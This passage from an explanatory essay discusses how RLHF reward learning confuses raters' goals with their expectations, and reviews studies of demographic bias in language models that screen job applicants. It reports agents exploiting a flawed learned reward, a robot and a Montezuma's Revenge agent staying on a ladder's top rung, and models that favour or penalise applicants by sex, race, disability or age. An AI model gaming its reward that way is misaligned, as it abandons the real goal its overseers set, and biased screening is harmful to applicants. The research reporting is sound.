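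Some violations of the axioms don't matter. For example, raters who ignore the future have a V of zero everywhere, which breaks the second axiom, but Marklund and Van Roy show that adding an imaginary situation to the model restores the result. The table shows when a learner that knows how the world works would recover the rater's goals from unlimited comparisons.

| How the rater really chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
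|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, with accurate beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it fails for raters who judge each action against what they wrongly think is the best one. Whether people do this is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how researchers ask. For example, someone watching a person buy a winning lottery ticket could approve of the result or disapprove of the purchase. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change the raters instead of the preference model. One of its three methods is to train raters to follow a particular preference model. Another is to change the question raters answer, which had significant effects only in some settings.

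### When a little expectation gets into the reward

Separating r from V imperfectly may be little better than not separating them at all. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a reward function containing even a small amount of V can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Suppose a robot waits at the bottom of a ladder, where it has a 1% chance of getting to the top at each step. Each step at the top gives a reward of −1. From there the robot can either stay or collect a prize worth 20, after which it returns to the bottom. Collecting the prize whenever possible earns an average of 0.19 per step. Raters like to see the robot at the top because they expect it to get the prize next, so suppose the learned reward for being there is 1 instead of −1. Under the learned rewards, collecting prizes earns 0.21 per step and staying at the top earns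 1. The robot therefore stays at the top, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues cite a similar failure from 2018 in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a learned reward function had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They doubt that any method will separate means from ends perfectly. The danger is greatest when the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

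### What the rater thinks the agent can do

What a rater expects to happen next depends partly on how competent they think the agent is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Suppose the cliff road takes 10 minutes, the inland road takes 20, and going over the edge is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. The cliff road is then as bad, on average, as an 11-minute drive for a car with a 0.1% chance of going over, and as bad as a 60-minute drive for a car with a 5% chance. A rater who thinks the car is an excellent driver will prefer the cliff road, and training a mediocre driver on that preference could lead it to take the cliff road and go over the edge.

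In their model, raters judge actions by cumulative advantage, calculated using the behaviour they expect from the trained agent rather than perfect behaviour. The ideal beliefs about that behaviour are those that would lead raters to give the ratings that produce the best agent. If the agent can learn to act perfectly and the ratings are unlimited and noise-free, raters should assume it will act perfectly. Otherwise, they may need to allow for the agent's limits.

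Dandekar and colleagues also limit how much a wrong belief can cost. If a rater's estimate of the value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ, then

performance ≥ ideal performance − δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight on later rewards. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 20. If the agent spends only 5% of its time in that situation, weighted in the same way, the limit falls to 1. The result assumes one-step clips, noiseless ratings and an agent that learns each situation separately and obeys every rating. The proof also treats the ideal beliefs as if they gave the trained agent's actual values, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

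They then simulated an agent on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent sometimes acted at random, and simulated raters held different beliefs about how often it did. The table gives the trained agent's average score.

| Randomness the rater assumes | Agent acts randomly 0% of the time | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
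| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was 10%, where raters who assumed a perfect agent did better than those who were right. Assuming a perfect agent lowered the result by about one point when the agent was random half the time, while assuming any randomness in a perfect agent lowered it by more than four.

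To test whether such beliefs affect real ratings, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster and a more cautious drive. All the driving was legal. After attention checks and other filtering, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly dropped eight to leave 46 in each group.

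People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash gave more cautious answers would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

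The study shows that what raters see beforehand can change their preferences, but there is weaker evidence that this happened because their beliefs about the car changed. Participants who saw the crash wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities, as scored by GPT-4, but they wrote them immediately after watching it. The video may also have made them more anxious about driving in general. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, and the videos could also have affected their confidence. Nobody trained a car on the ratings, so their effect on how a trained car would drive is unknown.

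### Removing beliefs or correcting them

The two papers differ in what the learner should take from the rater. Marklund and Van Roy want the learner to separate the rater's goals from the rater's beliefs and discard the beliefs. On the cliff road, their learner would ideally find that the penalty is 1 for each minute and 1,000 for a crash, and put the rater's faith in the car into V. The car would then use its own 5% estimate and drive inland, even though the rater preferred the cliff road.

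That requires the car to have an accurate estimate of how well it drives. The clips must also include some crashes. If they always end before the car goes over the edge, how bad the rater considers a crash affects the ratings only through V, and a learner that discards V loses the rater's values along with their beliefs.

Dandekar and colleagues instead ask which beliefs a rater ought to hold. Their simulated agent learned its behaviour directly from the ratings, without a separate reward function, so it could not later replace the raters' beliefs with better ones. For training of this kind, they recommend telling raters about the agent's limitations and regularly showing them clips of its current behaviour. Accurate information likewise led Judge B to release Sutton. The clips have to be representative, because a developer who hid the failures would be manipulating the ratings.

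### Ratings of language models

Nobody seems to have tested either theory on people's ratings of language models. One reason is that most RLHF for these models treats an answer as a single step, which, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, removes most of the difference between the theories. If a rater scores an answer 8, the learner can't tell whether the answer is worth 8 in itself or is worth 2 and leads the rater to expect another 6. Comparing clips that end in the same situation would help, but two different conversations never end in the same situation, because the situation includes everything said so far.

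There is evidence that raters of language models forecast poorly. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, showed 126 people pairs of step-by-step plans, written by language models, for answering maths and trivia questions. The participants chose the plan they expected to help more and then followed one picked at random. The plan that most people preferred was more helpful 52% of the time for maths and 55.7% for trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. People did about equally well with the plans they had chosen and those they had rejected.

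One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. A plan with two simpler searches worked every time. The preference seems to reflect a false belief about the search tool, although Balepur and colleagues did not measure or model what people believed. Participants followed each plan only about seven times on average, so errors in measuring helpfulness may have pulled the percentages towards 50%.

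Some developers simulate what happens next so that raters don't have to predict it. Liang and colleagues did this for shopping advice. They then had people use the chatbots in made-up shopping scenarios. Participants' first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate judgements had no significant correlation with how good their choices were. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) applies the idea to chatbots that can either answer immediately or ask what the user meant. Simulated users reply to the question, and the preference depends on whether the final answer is the one they wanted.

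## Language models that screen job applicants

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further on example answers and people's ratings, a stage called post-training. A model that favours one group when screening job applicants could have learned to do so at either stage, for example by copying past selectors, as the St George's program did, or by learning what raters approve of.

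Economists' tests for discrimination are easier to run on a model than on an employer. A researcher can give a model the same résumé eight times, changing only the stated race, sex or disability, without the earlier versions affecting its later responses. The results are harder to interpret, because the tests assume a decision-maker with preferences and beliefs.

### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

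Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, invented 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. They drew each candidate's education, experience, grades and skills at random from public data about the occupation. They wrote eight versions of each résumé, one stating each combination of male or female, White or Black, and disabled or not. Each of 29 models read 70,800 pairs of résumés and picked one candidate from each pair.

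The researchers fitted the choices with this equation, plus a correction for the order of the résumés:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ β × (difference in group) + Σ δ × (difference in qualifications)

This is the noisily rational formula with two options. Each β measures how much belonging to a group adds to a candidate's value, and each δ measures how much a qualification adds.

| Group | Human employers | 9 models before post-training | 20 models after post-training |
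|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +4% | +3% | +13% |
| Black candidates, compared with White | −32% | +2% | +8% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | −41% | −3% | −6% |

A figure of +13% means that, given a man and a woman with identical qualifications, the models would pick the woman about 53% of the time. This advantage is roughly equal to that of another year of education. All 20 post-trained models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but the effect of disability varied from model to model.

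The human figures come from a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent made-up applications to real employers. The comparison is rough, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to pick one. The comparison also depends on which human studies are used. One large experiment with major American companies, which Wang and colleagues also cite, found a racial gap of about 9% instead of 32%.

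Forcing models to choose between candidates may exaggerate their bias. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) let models decline to choose between equally qualified candidates, but most still picked a candidate more than 10% of the time. When forced to choose, the models selected White men least often, although GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups.

### Before and after post-training

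In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) had also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suspected that efforts to correct bias during post-training were responsible. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of post-training by comparing ten models before and after it. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

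But the weights on qualifications also rose, by 235% to 352%. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random. In the noisily rational formula, cutting the noise to a quarter multiplies every measured weight by four, even if the model's values stay the same. Dividing each group effect by the weight on a year of work experience cancels this multiplier. The table gives these ratios, calculated from the published estimates for the matched pairs.

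| Group | Effect before post-training, in months of experience | Effect after post-training, in months of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black candidates | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled candidates | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Measured this way, the advantages grew by about a fifth and the disability penalty shrank. Measuring against any of the other four qualifications changes the amounts but not the directions. Most of the amplification therefore seems to come from the models becoming less random. The amplification still affects applicants, because a less random model applies its weights more consistently. An employer could avoid it by using a model without post-training, but would also lose most of the model's ability to recognise a good candidate.

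### Strong credentials and missing ones

Wang and colleagues also found that the group effects depend on what is in the résumé. Post-trained models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills. Among candidates without a disability, one standard deviation of skill added 0.19 to the log-odds for a White man and 0.32 for a White woman.

The opposite happened when information was missing. Candidates with no work experience had no employment section, the only place where skills were listed. Without that section, the advantage for women fell from 0.14 to 0.10 and the penalty for disabled candidates grew from 0.07 to 0.12. For Black candidates, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, although the matched pairs suggest that post-training moved it in the same direction.

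Phelps's formula for statistical discrimination can produce both patterns. Suppose an employer believes that north-side workers average 60 and south-side workers average 50, but weights test scores at 0.5 for the north side and 0.8 for the south side, perhaps because south-side workers seem to vary more in ability. The employer then estimates a north-side worker who scores 80 at 70, and a south-side worker with the same score at 74. With no score, the employer falls back on the averages of 60 and 50, so having a strong credential rather than none raises the estimate more for south-side workers.

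For this reason, Wang and colleagues call the models' behaviour consistent with statistical discrimination. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model discriminated little on average but weighed signs of productivity differently for different groups. A preference could explain part of this, though, because someone who wanted to reward people for succeeding despite obstacles would also give disabled candidates extra credit for the same skills.

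Wang and colleagues leave open whether the beliefs implied by the models' choices are accurate. Their experiment can't test this, because the candidates are invented and will never do the job.

The study suggests that disabled applicants fare worst because post-training data contains less about disability. In the safety data for Olmo 3, the only models in the study with fully public training data, arguments for disabled people's equality were 34% less common than arguments for gender equality and 40% less common than arguments for racial equality. This gap fits the results but doesn't establish the cause, since nobody retrained a model on more balanced data.

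### Gaps that stay constant

Ze Wang and Michael Thaler had earlier worked on a test intended to separate taste from statistical discrimination in models. In that study, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, gave ten models 300 résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, each in three versions: male, female and no stated gender. The models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé. They repeated this with résumés cut to about 10%, 40% and 60% of their content, then fitted

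gap in rank = α + β × log(number of words)

Like the method of giving employers extra test scores, JobFair treats a gap that changes with more information (a nonzero β) as statistical discrimination and a constant gap as taste-based. Seven of the ten models ranked men significantly lower in at least one industry. In eight of the ten, the gap showed no significant trend with résumé length, so JobFair classes any bias in those models as taste-based.

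A fixed false belief can produce the same result. Suppose an employer estimates ability with Phelps's formula and gives the résumé more weight as it gets longer, from 0.2 up to 0.8. The table shows how many more points a woman would get than a man with the same résumé under three possible explanations.

| Why the employer favours women | Gap with a short résumé (weight 0.2) | Medium résumé (0.5) | Long résumé (0.8) |
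|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly believes that women's ability averages 5 points higher | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Wrongly believes that women stay in the job longer, which is worth 3 points | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prefers to hire women and treats this as worth 3 points | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A longer résumé can't correct the belief about staying in the job, because a résumé doesn't show whether an applicant will stay. JobFair would class this belief as a taste, and Judge B's extra ten points for every south-side defendant would also look like one.

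The lack of a trend is weak evidence because the researchers could easily have missed a real one. To allow for running 100 tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0005. But the method can detect some inferences. GPT-4o's gap clearly changed with résumé length when the researchers varied how far applicants lived from work or whether they had been employed the year before.

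### Stereotypes from chance successes

Because a model's training data already contains stereotypes about men and women, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used fictional groups in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* to test whether models would develop new stereotypes. The model plays a consultant filling 40 jobs in a fictional city. For each job, it chooses among four candidates, one from each group (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and is then told whether the hire succeeded. Every hire has a 90% chance of success, regardless of group or job, but the model isn't told this.

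The researchers measured how concentrated each group became in particular types of job. There were four types, with doctors and teachers in one, for example, and janitors and cashiers in another. The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly across the four types and 2 if each group works in only one. Random hiring scored 0.25, human participants 0.84 and the leading models 1.39 on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did.

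Most of this pattern came from chance. The same group usually got different jobs from one run to the next, whereas real racial groups got much the same jobs each time. Random hiring would score 0.25 over 40 jobs, but only about 0.02 over 400 jobs divided equally among the groups. When the researchers had models fill 400 jobs with no earlier results to learn from, every model scored below 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered without reasoning first, so it may have started with some associations.

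The separation doesn't prove that the models believed Tufas made better doctors. If a Tufa doctor succeeds, hiring another has no downside, because the other groups are no more likely to succeed. A consultant who suspected that all four groups were identical would have no reason to switch to another group.

In another version, each group had a 90% chance of success in one type of job and 75% to 85% in the others. When asked afterwards which group was best at a job, two models were right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to explore. But even a consultant who divided the 40 jobs evenly would see only two or three results for each combination of group and job type, too few to tell 90% from 75%.

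Telling the models to be fair helped somewhat, but giving them a bonus for variety worked much better. The bonus changes what the models are rewarded for, so it can spread hires across groups whether or not the models have false beliefs about those groups. It can also reduce the number of successful hires when the groups actually differ.

### Biases that many models share

An applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer can try another, but this helps less if both use models with the same bias. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from different developers choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. Names signalled race and gender, and graduation dates signalled age. The researchers tested each model before and after post-training.

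Post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in that direction. The changes for race and gender were smaller and came largely from one or two models. Wang and colleagues found more consistent effects, perhaps because their résumés stated race and gender outright.

Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this increase came from the models agreeing more about who was better qualified. Ten models that always identified the better applicant would all reject the same half. The effect of bias appears in the difference between age groups. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

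Comparing models with one another can miss a bias they share, just as comparing white and Black officers in Florida could miss a prejudice common to both groups. All ten post-trained models favored younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, so an employer who compared one with another might not notice the age bias.

### Whether a model has tastes or beliefs

If a model had a general preference for women, we would expect it to favour them whatever the task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés from the same public collection that JobFair used. All five gave higher average estimates to the male versions, by about 1% to 3%. One of them, GPT-3.5, was one of the two models most biased against men in JobFair.

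Part of the salary gap arose because the researchers described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". But when they gave both versions the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models. Perhaps a salary estimate predicts what employers pay, while a score reflects values the model has learned. If so, "taste for women" describes GPT-3.5's scores rather than a preference that guides all its outputs.

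There is better evidence that models have something like beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) told models what threshold to use and inferred from their choices which one they actually used. Weaker models departed from the instructions, but their choices still varied as if they depended on an underlying degree of belief. The strongest models followed the instructions much more closely. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models' decisions in simplified medical diagnosis tasks revealed information missing from their stated probabilities, although the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. A strong model's stated probabilities may therefore be informative, but neither study tested this in hiring.

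Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for beliefs inside three small models. They averaged a model's internal activity as it read statements by experts, did the same for statements by beginners, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing competence. Shifting the activity away from competence cut the share of applicants that Gemma-2-9B would hire from 78% to 53%, and the share for Llama-3-8B from 95% to 41%.

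The models' internal competence scores differed between demographic groups even though their hiring rates did not differ significantly. The models may resemble an employer who expects less of a group but also sets a lower bar for it, so that the belief and the taste cancel out. Or the score differences may have been too small to change the models' yes-or-no answers. In Llama-3-8B, the scores may not measure competence, since the applicants it rejected often scored higher than those it accepted.

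Wang and colleagues also looked inside models, but they measured how much a stated group membership pushed the model towards choosing a candidate. Either a belief or a taste could produce that push, so the measurement can't distinguish between them.

*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025) reports that models often gave bringing diversity to the workplace as their reason for picking a candidate, which is a value and not a prediction about performance. But the reason a model gives may not be what caused its choice, so these explanations don't settle whether the choice reflected values or information.

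### Giving a model accurate figures

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by defining a false belief as one that accurate information would correct. Bohren and colleagues gave human employers the true averages for each group. None of the hiring studies described here did the same with a model, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

The fictional city would be convenient for this test because the researchers set the true success rates. The test would work better in a version where the groups differ, because if every group succeeds 90% of the time, a model told this could keep hiring the same groups and do just as well. The researchers would let the model develop its habits, then give it the true rates. If it switched to the best group for each job, its earlier choices probably reflected a lack of information, but if it understood the figures and didn't switch, it would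 be acting on a preference or a habit.

Using models would also let researchers fix two weaknesses in the experiment with human employers. They could continue the same conversation with and without the figures, which would provide the missing comparison group. They could also ask one copy of the model for its current predictions about each group and have another copy make the hiring decision, so that the question couldn't influence the choice.

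The main difficulty is that a prompt mentioning race and performance might trigger behaviour learned in post-training, regardless of the figures. To check for this, researchers could swap the groups' figures in some copies of the conversation. A model that responded the same way to both versions would be reacting to the subject rather than the information.
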